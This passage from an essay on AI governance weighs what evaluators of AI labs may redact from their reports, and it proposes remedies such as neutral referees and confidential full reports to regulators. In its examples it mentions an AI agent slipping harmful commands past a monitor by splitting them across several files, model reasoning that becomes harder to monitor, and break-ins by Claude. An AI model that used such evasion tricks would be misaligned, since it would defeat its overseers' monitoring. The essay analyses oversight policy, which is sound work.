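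2. Strong protection is therefore justified only when publication would do serious and lasting harm to people outside the company.
3. Information that spreads a dangerous capability would do such harm.
4. Most of the other information that developers want to withhold would not.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a good case for the first premise. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues that no settled methods exist yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so a verdict without its evidence is of little use. Published evidence lets outside scientists form their own views and see which evaluators are competent. It also helps rival developers copy good safety practices, which they mostly learn about from each other's public documents. She accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property.

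Developers will object most to reserving strong protection for information that could harm people outside the company. A training method can be very expensive to discover, and the law protects trade secrets partly to encourage such investment. Outside access is also mostly voluntary, and a company that expected to lose its secrets might refuse it. These are good reasons for some commercial protection, such as delayed disclosure. They don't justify permanent secrecy about a danger to the public, and they weaken once the law requires access.

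The harm from spreading a capability is clearest for model weights and for working instructions for an attack. Training information varies in how much it helps a rival, and even knowing that an approach worked can save some time. If "could accelerate other AI developers" is enough to justify a redaction, almost anything an evaluator learns about a leading laboratory could be redacted. A better test would be whether the information would save a competent rival months of work or give a less skilled person a dangerous ability.

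The last premise has an exception. Instructions for getting past a safeguard don't make a model more capable, but they could help someone steal or misuse one. So the conclusion should also cover details that would help someone get past a safeguard still in use. With that addition, the argument seems sound, though decisions about individual facts will still be difficult.

### Three examples

Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitor misses an AI agent's harmful commands when the agent splits them across several files. Publishing the trick would help a thief, and perhaps a misaligned model that read about it online. Publishing the monitor's failure rate, say 30 per cent of test attacks, would help them very little and would let the public judge how far to trust the monitor. The company could withhold the trick until it had fixed the weakness. Security researchers often give software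 companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, which prevents companies from delaying disclosure indefinitely. A weakness that nobody knows how to fix would need a longer delay, but the failure rate should still be published at once.

Suppose a new training method makes a model better at programming but its reasoning harder to read. The recipe deserves strong protection because it would help a rival build a more capable model. The effect on monitoring doesn't deserve the same protection, because it bears directly on whether the developer can control the model. A rival told that the reasoning has become less readable might guess part of the method, but that risk seems worth taking for such an important warning.

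An embarrassing incident is the easiest of the three, because a developer's embarrassment is no reason for secrecy. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the fourth of Claude's break-ins, which Anthropic's first search missed. Publishing it damaged Anthropic's reputation but gave nobody a new capability. The affected organisation might reasonably want time to repair its systems, and a report can leave out working attack code.

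### Remedies

Deciding in advance which categories of information can stay secret prevents a developer from inventing a reason to hide a bad result. This works well for monitoring failures and incidents, where a report can usually separate the finding from the dangerous details. It would have helped less with METR's November assessment, because Anthropic considers information about computing and training commercially sensitive, and evaluators need that sort of evidence to measure how fast research is going. Even narrow categories can include most of the answer to some questions.

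A neutral referee could settle disputes over whether to redact individual passages. METR has already done part of this job. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons for them. METR could only comment on the redactions, but a referee could order a passage restored. The referee would be one more person who might leak the secret, so it would make sense for them to read disputed passages at the developer's office.

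OpenAI has a similar arrangement with Transluce, which can take disputes to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is meant to be independent, but it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit is not overseeing the company as closely as its agreements require, and thinks the nonprofit may lack the staff and access to do so. A referee appointed jointly by the developer and the evaluator, with a deadline for each ruling, would be more convincing.

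Commercial secrets lose value with time, so release on a set date suits them, as do cooling-off periods. Anthropic could promise to publish the evidence behind METR's November estimate on a fixed date, except for anything still dangerous. Outsiders could then check METR's judgement, and expecting that check would give an evaluator a reason to be careful. But the evidence would come too late to affect decisions about the current models, so the evaluator's conclusions and main doubts should be published sooner.

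For urgent decisions, the better option is to give a regulator the full report and the public a summary. The regulator could act on the evidence without publishing it, and could penalise a company whose summary was misleading. California has a limited version of this. Large developers must regularly send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the state keeps these summaries confidential. But the developer chooses what to include, and an emergency agency would need specialists to question it. The EU's arrangement is stronger, at least as written, because its AI Office receives full reports.

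A regulator with full reports from every developer would also be an attractive target for spies. It could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive evidence on the developers' premises and keeping only hashes of it. The public would still have to trust the regulator, and would have some reason to do so if an evaluator were free to publish its disagreement with the official summary.
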